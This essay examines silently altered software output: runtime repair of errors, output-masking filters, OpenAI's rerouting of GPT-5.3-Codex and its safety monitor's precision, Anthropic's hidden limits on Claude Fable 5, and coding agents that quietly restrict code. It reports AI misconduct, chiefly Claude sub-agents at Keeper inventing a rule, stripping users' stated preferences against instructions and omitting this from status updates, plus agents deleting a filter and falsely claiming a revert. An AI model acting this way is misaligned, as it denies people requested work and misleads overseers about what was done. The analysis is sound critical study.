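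One such filter was built into a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. It was for programs in C, a language that lets a program write past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data, which can corrupt other data or let an attacker take control. The compiler added a check to each memory access. The program discarded invalid writes and continued, and it received made-up values for invalid reads. These values cycled through small integers because a constant could leave the program stuck in a loop that ended only when it read some other value.

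One example was Mutt, an email program that had to convert folder names from one text encoding to another. It reserved space for twice the length of the original name, which wasn't always enough. In the ordinary version, a long converted name overran the space and corrupted memory. The failure-oblivious version discarded the excess characters, so Mutt requested a folder with a truncated name, and the mail server reported that no such folder existed. Mutt already had code to handle that routine error, so the user could go on reading other mail.

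The researchers compared three versions of each of five programs (Mutt, Pine, Sendmail, Apache and Midnight Commander): the ordinary version, one that stopped at the first invalid access, and the failure-oblivious one. Known attacks crashed or subverted the ordinary versions. The versions that stopped at an invalid access were safe but sometimes useless. Pine, an email program, stopped while loading a mailbox that contained a malicious message, so the mailbox's owner couldn't read any mail until someone removed the message by other means. The failure-oblivious versions resisted the attacks and kept serving legitimate requests. The extra checks made some operations several times slower, though users of interactive programs might not notice.

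The fail-fast school holds that a program should stop as soon as it detects that something is wrong. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, wanted each software module either to work correctly or to signal failure and stop. Most faults in mature software come from temporary conditions, Gray argued, so a restart from a clean state usually succeeds. Shore (2004), in *Fail Fast*, added that stopping makes bugs easier to find. If the setting for a program's maximum number of connections is missing and the program silently uses 10, nobody may notice until customers complain of unexplained slowness, whereas if it stops with an error that names the missing setting, a developer can fix it in minutes.

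Pine is a hard case for Gray because the malicious message is still in the mailbox after a restart. Rinard's approach has trouble with the hospital's dose total. If a failure-oblivious program discarded the write that stored the 400 mg record, it could carry on to a total of 350. Rinard and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They attributed their results to servers' short "error propagation distances", meaning that an error in one request seldom affects the next, whereas an error in a running total carries forward. Their compiler could also log the invalid accesses, which meets part of Shore's objection as long as someone reads the log.

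### Language models that repair a running program

Failure-oblivious computing applies the same crude rule to every error, whereas a language model can look at the particular error and write a repair for it. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 265 errors from 18 real software projects. When a program hit an error, the system paused it and let a model inspect the code and the values in memory. The model then wrote repair code, which ran inside the paused program before it resumed.

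The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.6-Terra, got the program to finish in 38.11% of cases and to pass the relevant test in 28.68%, so about a quarter of those that finished failed the test. One possible reason is that the system resumes after the failed statement without retrying it. If that statement is a loop, its remaining iterations may never run. In the dose program, a malformed third record could interrupt the loop after it had added 200 and 150, and unless the repair completed the sum, the program would continue with a total of 350.

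Passing the test didn't make a repair safe either. Pillow, a library for handling images, raises an error when an image file ends too early. An agent can get past it with one line:

```python
ImageFile.LOAD_TRUNCATED_IMAGES = True
```

The program now loads the damaged image and continues. But the setting applies to the whole library, so Pillow also skips some integrity checks on images it loads later. A test that covers only the first image passes without catching this.

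To catch such effects, Tan and colleagues built HealGuard. Developers list the operations they want to protect, such as deleting a file or running a security check, along with the input that controls each one. HealGuard marks every value that the repair creates or changes and follows those marks through the program. In the paper's notation, τ(s) is the set of marks on the controlling input when the program reaches a protected operation s, and a run e is safe if

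τ(s) = ∅ for every s in S(e)

where S(e) contains all the protected operations that the run reaches. In the Pillow case, the repair marks the setting, the setting controls the integrity check, and the run violates the rule. HealGuard analyses the code before the program resumes, and if that is inconclusive, it checks again at each protected operation while the program runs.

HealGuard flagged 95 (17.4%) of 545 repaired runs that passed their tests. Some of the 95 were probably harmless. On 684 cases built to evaluate it, HealGuard caught all 342 unsafe ones but also blocked 234 of the 342 safe ones, a false positive rate of 68.42%. That rate could be quite different in ordinary use, because every case in the evaluation contained a protected operation.

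Tan and colleagues accept the false alarms because a wrongly blocked repair just results in the original error, which would have happened anyway. This is close to the fail-fast position, except that if HealGuard rejects a repair after its code has run, it raises the original error without undoing what the repair has already changed.

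## Answers masked, cut short, rerouted or weakened before they arrive

HealGuard checks repairs to a program that is already running. A hosted model's safeguards act earlier, after a developer sends a request and before the answer arrives. The developer never receives the unaltered answer, so they cannot compare it with the altered one.

### Masked and "fixed" answers

Filters mask personal data to keep names, addresses and phone numbers from people who shouldn't see them. The masking is obvious in a letter, but in code one placeholder may replace several different values and so merge things that should stay separate.

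Suppose a hospital asks a model for a Python dictionary, which pairs each key with a value, listing the doctors on call and their wards. Here is the model's answer, followed by the version that arrives after a filter has replaced every email address with three asterisks:

```python
on_call = {
    "anna@hospital.example": "cardiology",
    "ben@hospital.example": "renal",
    "carla@hospital.example": "surgery",
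}

on_call = {
    "***": "cardiology",
    "***": "renal",
    "***": "surgery",
}
```

Python accepts repeated keys and keeps only the last value, so the masked dictionary has a single entry, for surgery. The program will probably get an error if it tries to email "***", but if it only counts the doctors on call, it returns 1 instead of 3, with no sign that the keys were masked. Numbered placeholders would have kept the entries separate and the count correct.

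A filter can also mistake other data for personal data. The largest number that fits in a signed 32-bit integer, 2147483647, has ten digits and starts with an area code for Dallas, so a filter that looks for American phone numbers might mask it. A Python file with bare asterisks in place of a number will not run. If the number is inside quotation marks, as in many settings files, the mask may go unnoticed until a program tries to use the setting.

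Some filters correct an answer instead of masking it, as Guardrails AI's "fix" setting does. If a filter guarded against overdoses by lowering any single amount above 300 mg to 300 mg, the patient's three records of 200, 150 and 400 mg would become 200, 150 and 300 mg, and the total would be 650 mg instead of 750 mg. Running the same check again wouldn't reveal the change, because the corrected list would pass.

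### Answers that stop partway

Many services stream an answer, sending it in small pieces as the model generates it. A safeguard that triggers late can stop the stream, but it can't take back what the caller has already received. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how this can happen to API customers whose data the company doesn't retain. If OpenAI's systems classify one of their requests as suspicious, the API may return an error with the code `cyber_policy`, and in a streamed reply the error can arrive among the events that carry the answer.

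Suppose a model is writing these lines, with invented limits, to decide whether a patient may have another dose:

```python
total = sum(record["mg"] for record in records)
approved = total + new_dose <= 900
if patient["kidney_disease"]:
    approved = total + new_dose <= 450
```

The effect of a cut-off depends on where it falls.

| Last line to arrive | What happens when the hospital runs the code |
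|---|---|
| First | An error, as soon as anything needs the value of `approved` |
| Second | The program runs and applies the 900 mg limit to everyone |
| Third | A syntax error, because the condition has nothing after it |
| Fourth | The program works as intended |

A patient with kidney disease has had 350 mg and is due another 200 mg. The full program compares the 550 mg total with a limit of 450 mg and withholds the dose, but the two-line version compares it with a limit of 900 mg and approves the dose.

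Whether anyone runs the fragment depends on the code that receives the stream. Here is a simplified version of a common pattern:

```python
code = ""
for event in stream:
    if event.type == "text":
        code += event.text
save(code)
```

The loop collects text, ignores all other events, including the error, and then saves whatever it has. The developer can prevent this by saving the code only after an event that marks the reply as complete. With Claude, the program must also check the field that marks a refusal.

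### GPT-5.3-Codex and the unannounced switch

Checking that an answer is complete doesn't reveal whether a different model wrote it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents and the first that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the classification as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out. According to the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI might automatically route requests with signs of elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2.

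OpenAI's monitor had two tiers. A fast classifier flagged content about cybersecurity, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower reasoning model then sorted the flagged content by risk. The monitor was designed to detect harmful actions and "high-risk dual use", meaning work such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning that can help both defenders and attackers.

Two measures describe how well such a monitor works:

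recall = dangerous items flagged ÷ all dangerous items

precision = dangerous items flagged ÷ all items flagged

On OpenAI's test set, the reasoning model had a recall of 77.8% for users' prompts and 88.8% for the model's responses. Its precision was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for responses, so about three-quarters of the responses it flagged belonged in a lower-risk category. The set was deliberately hard, with borderline cases and attacks that had gotten past an earlier version of the monitor, so these figures can't be applied directly to ordinary traffic. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous requests, and that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk work.

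If dangerous requests are rare, even a much more accurate monitor can flag more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are dangerous, and the monitor catches 888 of them but also flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 4,995 harmless requests, more than five for each dangerous one it catches.

How much a rerouted user lost depended on the task. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2 by only 1.2 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real-world software engineering. The gap was 15.1 points (77.3% against 62.2%) on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which measures how well a coding agent works by typing commands, and 26.8 points on OSWorld-Verified, in which the agent operates a desktop computer. A user fixing an ordinary bug might never have noticed the switch, but one whose agent was setting up a server might have had to redo the work.

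One subscriber did notice. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, the subscriber described using GPT-5.3-Codex from the morning of 12 February until it suddenly became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on Codex's detailed logs and found a reply that included these fields:

```
"type": "response.completed"
"status": "completed"
"error": null
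"model": "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11"
```

The reply had finished without an error, and only the model's name showed that anything had changed. The slowness alone would have been weak evidence of a change, because one user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, found the new model itself about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI had warned that its monitoring might affect developers doing security-related work while it calibrated its classifiers. A bug then also affected people the system should never have flagged for cyber abuse. The company appears to have fixed the bug quickly. It isn't clear from the log whether the bug or a real classifier match had affected the Hacker News subscriber, who later wrote that the problem had come back despite identity verification.

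Codex began notifying users of rerouting after they had complained about it. A passage in the forum thread, apparently copied from OpenAI, described plans to tell users in every version of Codex when a security check had rerouted them. *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026) added such a notice to Codex's code on 16 February, eleven days after the launch. The software now compared the model it had requested with the one the server reported. If they differed, even partway through a reply, it displayed a warning for that turn, with directions for verifying one's identity to regain access.

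Other programs that connect to Codex received the warning as an artificial user message beginning with "Warning:", so they would have to search the text to detect it. A further change added a notification called `model/rerouted`, with separate fields for the requested model, the replacement and the reason. It defined only one reason, high-risk cyber activity, but the developers wanted the format to cover others later, such as capacity planning. Recording the reason helps distinguish a safeguard from a switch made to spread the load between servers, since the user may get the same weaker code either way.

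The first version of the warning could be wrong because it relied partly on the model name in the body of the reply. Less than a day after Matin's change, a developer named Shijie Rao removed that check to make false warnings less likely, according to the project's *Commit graph* (2026). The Hacker News subscriber's evidence also came from a model name in the body of a reply, but it is still fairly good evidence, since a formatting quirk is unlikely to change "GPT-5.3-Codex" to "GPT-5.2".

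On the API, OpenAI uses errors instead. Under its current rules, which cover newer cybersecurity models, it can temporarily suspend access if a customer's traffic looks suspicious enough, and requests then return the `cyber_policy` error. If a company gives each end user a separate safety identifier, it may lose access only for the user concerned, after warnings and a human review; otherwise it may lose access for everyone. OpenAI released a Safety Usage Dashboard for API customers on 23 June (*Changelog*, 2026).

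### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology safeguards came with a notice, but Anthropic chose not to include one with the safeguard for work on building frontier language models.

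Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 originally described safeguards whose targets included pretraining pipelines (which prepare and feed in the text for a model's main training run), the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards would "limit effectiveness" without Fable 5 falling back to a different model, and that they "will not be visible to the user". The company later rewrote the passage, but Willison (2026) had quoted the original at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the day after the release.

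It named three possible methods. Prompt modification rewords the request or adds instructions that the user doesn't see. Steering vectors shift the model's activations, by the h + αv method described earlier. The last, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small addition to a finished model and leaves nearly all its weights alone. In one common version, a grid of weights W becomes

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, about 0.4% as many. An operator can store this small addition next to the main model and apply it only to flagged requests.

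Anthropic introduced the list with "such as", so it's unclear which methods it used. None of the listed methods requires changing the model's name or the stated reason a reply ended, so someone reading the log that exposed the switch to GPT-5.2 would have seen nothing unusual here.

It's also unclear what a less effective answer would have looked like. A request for a data pipeline might have produced code that was slower than necessary, lacked a useful technique, or contained a mistake. According to the system card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. A customer who ran into such a failure would probably have assumed the model was malfunctioning.

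Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, more than 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, which would lower that share, but it could still be many times 0.03%. Customers could not check the estimate because they couldn't tell which of their answers the safeguard had weakened.

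The reaction was fast and mostly hostile. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed approach and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Some objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Willison found the justification rather like science fiction and didn't want a model that silently corrupted its replies to slow down research.

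Other objections would also have applied to a visible restriction. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about medical research that depends on AI development, such as work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The safeguard's effect on such projects would have depended on its precision, and Anthropic had said it was narrow.

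Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and argued that it supported the view that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. "Sabotage" suggests deliberate errors. Anthropic's passage didn't describe these, but the phrase "limit effectiveness" was too vague to rule them out.

Anthropic gave way almost at once. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said that it would make the safeguard visible. The revised system card is dated 11 June, two days after the release. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. (People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, which is a reason to make it broader.)

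### The fallback that replaced the limits

In the changelog of the revised card, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that an earlier version described a different safeguard. Requests about frontier model development now trigger the same kind of response as those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic still says that most AI development and research should be unaffected, but no longer gives a percentage. The current version does not identify the hidden methods Anthropic had planned to use.

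What happens to a flagged request depends on how it reached the model.

| How the request arrives | What happens | Where the notice appears |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers (Opus 4.8 at release) | The app tells the user which model handled the request |
| Messages API, by default | Anthropic blocks the request | The response gives a reason and a category |
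| Messages API, with the developer's own retry code | That code sends the request to another model | The developer's code gets the refusal first and decides what to pass on |
| Messages API, with server-side fallback switched on | A designated model answers | The response object records the switch |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and users can't turn this off | The interface emits a session event |

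A session event is a message from one piece of software to another, so a person sees it only if the interface displays it. Suppose a coding agent working overnight on a hospital's records system falls back from Fable 5 to Opus. The event may be in the session's history, but the engineer who reads the finished program the next morning has to know to look for it. The engineer may well not notice the switch, and if Opus made a mistake that Fable 5 would have avoided, the program has silently changed.

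The API's default avoids this, but it can halt harmless work. Anthropic said it had favoured robustness and coverage in its classifiers so it could launch sooner, and would improve their precision later. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, praised the model but thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Whose score is it?

Fallback also complicates choosing a model by its test scores. According to the system card, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the test of command-line work, while Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier triggered and the task fell back to the weaker model. These were harmless benchmark exercises, so in that sense the fallbacks were false positives, even when the task did involve security.

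Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the safeguards presumably account for most of the 3.7-point gap between them. But the gap is larger than a simple mixture of the two models would produce. If the fallbacks had landed on a random selection of trials and Opus had performed at its usual level on them, the expected score would be

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The classifiers may have flagged the tasks where Mythos 5 has its largest advantage. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 everywhere else, the whole 3.7-point loss came from about a fifth of the trials, on which it scored nearly 18 points lower than Mythos 5. A gap that large is plausible for security tasks, because Anthropic found Mythos 5 far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of security flaws. Switching models partway through a task may also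 lower the score, if Opus has to continue from a plan it would not have produced. Chance differences between runs could account for some of the gap too, and the overall scores don't show how much each effect contributed.

The choice of fallback setting could reverse the ranking. By default on the API, the same 20.9% of trials would have ended in a block. If each blocked trial had counted as a failure, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, which is below Opus 4.8's score, although Fable 5 would have been the stronger model on most of the tasks it was allowed to finish.

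When a fallback is visible, a tester can record which trials it affected and report them separately. Under the original safeguard, a test made up of frontier AI development tasks would have produced a single score, and the tester could not have told how much the deliberate weakening had lowered it.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a biology test for GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessors. Its models sometimes refuse such questions or give a "safe completion", which helps as much as possible while leaving out the risky part. OpenAI found that the "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 had refused or safe-completed 30% of the test's questions, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. This explained an apparent dip in GPT-5.2's ability. When OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, it counts refusals and safe completions as correct answers, so that they don't hide what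 the model can do. A customer comparing models for everyday work would want them counted as wrong, because someone else still has to do a refused task.

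## Restrictions a coding model writes into the program

The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic put around their hosted models act on one answer at a time. A restriction in the code itself lasts longer. Suppose a model writes the hospital's dose function like this:

```python
def total_dose(records):
    return sum(record["mg"] for record in records
               if "overdose" not in record["label"])
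```

For the patient with three records, the function returns 350 instead of 750. It will keep doing so until someone edits it, even if the hospital removes all its filters and cancels its account with the model's maker. The test for cause must therefore be whether the model, when it wrote the code, would have added the last line without its learned caution.

A word like "overdose" can make a coding model cautious even when the purpose is harmless. The model can then write code that skips a record or leaves out a column, or it can delete a function, and none of these changes has to produce a message.

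### A query about wildlife crime

The problem is easy to see in translations of old code, because the new version should return the same results as the old one.

The GDELT Project's *The Hidden Dangers Of Generative Coding (CodeGen) Guardrails* describes a code translation that went wrong. GDELT, which monitors news coverage around the world, had an eight-year-old database query that tracked reports of wildlife crime. The query was in an outdated dialect of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and GDELT tried to convert it to the current dialect with two Google tools of the time, Duet AI and Gemini Pro.

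Gemini refused several times, and one response falsely stated that it could not generate code. Other times, it rewrote the query and removed core functions. GDELT blamed two false positives. The topic triggered one, because a query for reports of crime shares much of its vocabulary with a request for help committing a crime. The output triggered the other, because it was a list of web addresses of public news outlets, which GDELT says Gemini's guardrails treated as a kind of personal information.

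Here is an invented query of this sort, followed by a version that has lost its addresses:

```sql
SELECT title, url FROM articles WHERE topic = 'wildlife crime';

SELECT title FROM articles WHERE topic = 'wildlife crime';
```

Both queries run and return the same number of rows. An analyst who wanted to open the articles would notice the missing column at once, and a program that only counted articles would not be affected. The change is dangerous when it affects the results but goes unnoticed. For example, a program that uses the addresses to remove duplicates, and falls back on titles when it finds none, would merge different articles that happened to have the same headline.

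GDELT worried that a junior developer might miss such changes, and that companies with little or no review would deploy them. It gave the example of a bank modernising its fraud detection code, which a model might mistake for code to commit fraud.

A model can also lose part of a query through an ordinary translation error. GDELT's explanation is still plausible, because the same query also produced outright refusals, which translation errors don't explain. But this is one organisation's account of one experiment with tools that Google has long since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how often current models do this.

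### The username filter

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers a larger collection of failures, which developers reported during ordinary work with coding models. The study started with 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the GitHub pages of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789 candidates. Three people reviewed these by hand and confirmed 547. "Safety" here means avoiding unintended harm during normal use, such as deleted files or broken systems, rather than resisting attackers.

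The researchers sorted the incidents into 33 types, and one incident could belong to several. They trained two other annotators, whose labels on two validation sets agreed almost perfectly with the first author's (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93 and 1.00).

| Type of failure | Incidents out of 547 |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 |
| Destructive operations, such as deleting files | 134 |
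| Getting around access controls | 100 |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 |
| False refusal | 12 |

In this classification, a false refusal is when an agent mistakes a safe, authorised command for a policy violation and blocks the work. In Al Hasan and Biswas's example, the agent's guardrails over-triggered on a developer's filter for moderating usernames, and the agent went further than blocking the work and deleted the filter against the developer's wishes.

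It isn't clear what set the agent off, but a username filter usually needs a list of the words it rejects, and such a list is full of slurs. An invented version shows how little an agent would have to delete:

```python
BANNED = {"slur_one", "slur_two"}

def allowed(username):
    return not any(word in username.lower() for word in BANNED)
```

If an agent empties the list of banned words because they are offensive, the function still runs. But it now allows every username, including the offensive ones the developer wanted to keep out.

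The count of 12 can't be turned into a rate, since nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without an incident. It probably also misses many silent changes, because developers can't report a missing condition until they notice it, and a refusal is much easier to notice. Since the label is about blocking, a reviewer might well have filed a silent rewrite under broken instructions instead.

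Agents often break instructions for reasons unrelated to safety, so a broken instruction is weak evidence of a safeguard unless something else points to one. In one incident from the much larger count of broken instructions, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without modifying any existing code. Although the task involved nothing sensitive, the agent changed a configuration file, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely claimed to have reverted the change.

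### Keeper's missing preferences

Keeper, a matchmaking company that uses AI, has an attraction model that predicts whether two members will find each other attractive. On 27 November 2026, Keeper's co-founder and chief executive, Jake Kozloski, wrote on X that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" in that model. He also accused Claude of intentionally sabotaging a separate model that estimates members' IQ.

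Mark (2026), in *Claude secretly rewrites dating app code*, a post on an investment blog, identifies the model as Claude Opus 5.5. Keeper's engineers ran it as a group of agents. In such a group, one run of the model coordinates the work and assigns parts of it to sub-agents, other runs with their own instructions. One sub-agent may draft a plan, another criticise it, and another write the code. They share information mainly through written notes, so a sub-agent may receive the plan's requirements without the engineer's request.

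Kozloski published excerpts from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the history of code changes. Faisal (2026), in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*, gives the fullest account of the timeline that Kozloski assembled from them:

| Date | What happened, according to Kozloski |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer tells Claude to benchmark every look preference that members have stated, and names hair colour, eye colour and skin tone. |
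| 20 October | The machine-learning lead asks Claude to include both members' ethnicities in the attraction model, and to keep each feature unless it hurts accuracy. Claude agrees. |
| An hour later | A planning sub-agent labels ethnicity a protected trait and blocks it unless leadership approves. |
| About half an hour after that | A critic sub-agent extends the restriction to skin tone. |
| 22 October | Claude logs that the restriction will stand unless the machine-learning lead objects. It then leaves skin tone out of a shortened Slack update to leadership. |
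| Later on 22 October | Claude tells an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences should stay. Another sub-agent removes them and presents this as a correction. |
| 19 November | Claude drafts an update for leadership which confirms that all stated preferences are working and doesn't mention the exclusions. |

Mark adds, from Kozloski's account, that the sub-agent that enforced the rule had instructions not to make design decisions, and that Claude described the change as fixing "two real problems". When Claude drafted the update in November, it acknowledged in its own notes that the system was dropping skin-tone preferences. Another agent later copied the restriction into a new project.

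The decisive step was the change of default on 20 October. The machine-learning lead had asked for something like this:

keep feature f, unless f hurts accuracy

After the planning sub-agent's edit, the rule was closer to this:

keep feature f, unless f hurts accuracy, or f is protected and leadership has not approved it

The second rule, which a human engineer might well have proposed as ordinary caution, works only if leadership knows there is something to approve. If the request for approval gets lost, the restriction becomes permanent without anybody having decided on it. The note that the rule would stand unless the lead objected has the same weakness, since the lead can't object to a rule they don't know about.

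The critic's extension also applied the restriction to a different kind of data. Ethnicity in the lead's request was a fact about each member that the model could use to make predictions, while skin tone in the engineer's request was something members had said they cared about. "Protected trait" comes from anti-discrimination law, where it limits how employers and landlords, for example, may treat people. Whether a matchmaking service should act on its members' racial preferences is a separate ethical question, which the engineers had already answered.

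### How blue eyes disappeared

Kozloski also shared a unit test, a small program that checks one part of a larger one. Its example is a member who rated two traits "very important", blue eyes and light skin. Instead of removing only the skin tone, Keeper's code discarded both preferences.

This invented code, which isn't Keeper's, would have the same effect:

```python
PROTECTED = {"ethnicity", "skin_tone"}

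entry = {
    "traits": {"skin_tone": "light", "eye_colour": "blue"},
    "weight": "very important",
}

def keep(entry):
    return not any(trait in PROTECTED for trait in entry["traits"])
```

The function checks whether an entry mentions any protected trait, and it returns `False` here because of skin tone. The program that calls it then discards the entry, eye colour included. To apply the restriction without this side effect, the code would have had to remove the one trait and keep the rest:

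```python
def clean(entry):
    traits = {name: value for name, value in entry["traits"].items()
              if name not in PROTECTED}
    return {**entry, "traits": traits}
```

The loss of eye colour is the plainest error in the whole dispute. Nobody had called eye colour protected, so the code was wrong even by the sub-agents' own rule. (The filter that dropped the nurse's entire record because of one word in its label made the same mistake.)

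It isn't clear who wrote the unit test. If a person wrote it during the investigation, it demonstrates the bug. If an agent wrote it alongside the restriction, the test may have listed the missing entry as the expected result. An engineer who later restored the preference would then have seen the test fail and might have concluded that the repair was wrong.

According to Faisal, Keeper's own evaluation found that the system had silently discarded the preferences of roughly 6.5% of the members who had written preferences about looks. Mark reports that nearly one in four of the discarded preferences also included traits unrelated to skin tone, such as hair colour, eye colour or body build, and these were lost too.

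A change of this size is hard for members to notice. More than nine in ten of the members who wrote preferences would see no difference, and the rest would still get matches. A member who got poor matches would be more likely to blame the dating pool than a missing database entry. Keeper says it is restoring the affected preferences.

### Over-caution or sabotage

Anthropic responded on the day of Kozloski's accusation, when other customers were making similar accusations about AI research. Edwin Wee Arbus wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) describes Arbus as a member of the company's communications team. Arbus wrote that Claude sometimes makes mistakes that other agents identify, but that this isn't sabotage.

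*One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Arbus's explanation that some reports looked like what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". Arbus added that users could ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and that Anthropic was working to reduce the behaviour in future models.

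The explanation fits the first half of Kozloski's timeline well. A sub-agent made up a rule, another widened it, and later ones followed it as if it had come from Keeper. But Arbus was writing about "some reports" in general and qualified the explanation with "as far as we can tell". The explanation is Anthropic's best guess about a group of complaints, and shouldn't be read as the result of an investigation at Keeper.

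Over-caution explains the status reports less well, because being too cautious about a rule would not obviously lead a model to leave it out of an update. The omission could still be innocent. A shorter update has to leave something out, and the run that wrote it may have treated the skin-tone rule as a minor detail or may not have had the relevant note in its context. These explanations fit the November draft less well if, as Mark reports, Claude's own notes mentioned the exclusion at the time. Even then, a false report doesn't show that the model intended to deceive. Al Hasan and Biswas call it "deception" when an agent claims without evidence to have done something, but they explicitly use the word for a pattern in the output rather than for the model's intent.

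The false report also limits Arbus's remedy, which is to ask Claude to list and remove the rules it has made for itself. That would probably have helped at Keeper if someone had asked in October and the relevant notes had turned up. But a manager told in an update that all preferences were working would have had no reason to ask.

*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) offers an explanation for silent changes that doesn't involve a safeguard. Developers want agents that can work through a long task without repeatedly checking in, so AI companies train models to make decisions on their own. When a user disagrees with one of those decisions, it looks like incompetence or sabotage. In Breunig's machine-learning experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to silently change many variables before the next run, and Breunig then had to find the changes and repeat the work. Instructions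 to freeze the variables and test one change at a time largely solved the problem.

Breunig had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and even with models whose guardrails had been removed, so agents' failure to report changes may come from how they work rather than from safety training. But Breunig was changing experiments, which didn't involve anything a model would consider a protected trait. At Keeper, the label is evidence that the content of the rule came from learned caution. If the excerpts are accurate, the most likely explanation seems to be that caution produced the restriction, and it stayed hidden because agents tend to make decisions without reporting them.

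That would make the case a silent change by the definition used here, because the model departed from its instructions to prevent a harm it associated with ethnicity. The instruction of 15 October had named skin tone, so the specification was unusually clear. A possible defence is that the lead allowed Claude to drop features that hurt accuracy. Kozloski's timeline gives a different reason for the removal, but Keeper's benchmark results would show whether accuracy was a factor.

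### What outsiders have checked

Kozloski found the changes by asking Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, to audit Keeper's code for "subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". That wording makes a model more likely to label an unexplained restriction as sabotage. The audit was a reasonable way to locate suspicious code, but it is poor evidence of why the code was there.

The logs and code history are better evidence, but the public has seen only the excerpts that Kozloski selected. Pearl qualifies the account with "assuming Kozloski's description is accurate". On the day of the accusation, Breunig had not yet seen anyone with such a complaint release full traces or a repeatable experiment. As of Faisal's report two days later, the two sides still interpreted the same logs differently, and no outsider had confirmed the sequence of events or the 6.5% figure. Kozloski has offered to show the underlying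 records to independent researchers in a live screenshare.

The accusation about the IQ model has even less support, because Kozloski was still collecting evidence for it. Poor predictions could have many causes, including the difficulty of estimating IQ from what members tell a dating service.

A confession from Claude would not prove anything either. Breunig points out that models almost always apologise when a user confronts them, even after good work, and suggests testing this by pretending to be angry.

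Some people objected to the product itself. Pearl quotes one X user who summarized Kozloski's complaint as "Claude is preventing me from vibecoding a race and iq based dating app". (Vibecoding means having a model write the code with little review.) People who share that objection may be glad the preferences disappeared, but Claude could have openly declined to include ethnicity in the model. Keeper could then have argued, written the code itself or bought another company's model. According to Kozloski, Claude instead agreed to the request, and the company spent a month believing that its members' preferences counted.

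### Weaker code without an added rule

At Keeper, an engineer who knew what to look for could find the restriction because it was a named rule. Training can also make a model's code worse in some area without adding any rule to the program.

During training, Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5.2's progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development, according to the November 2026 launch announcement, which Breunig quotes. These skills included writing efficient low-level code for AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. In these areas, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5. Anthropic also said that it doesn't alter these abilities while the model is serving users. It had done so with Fable 5 for about two days in June.

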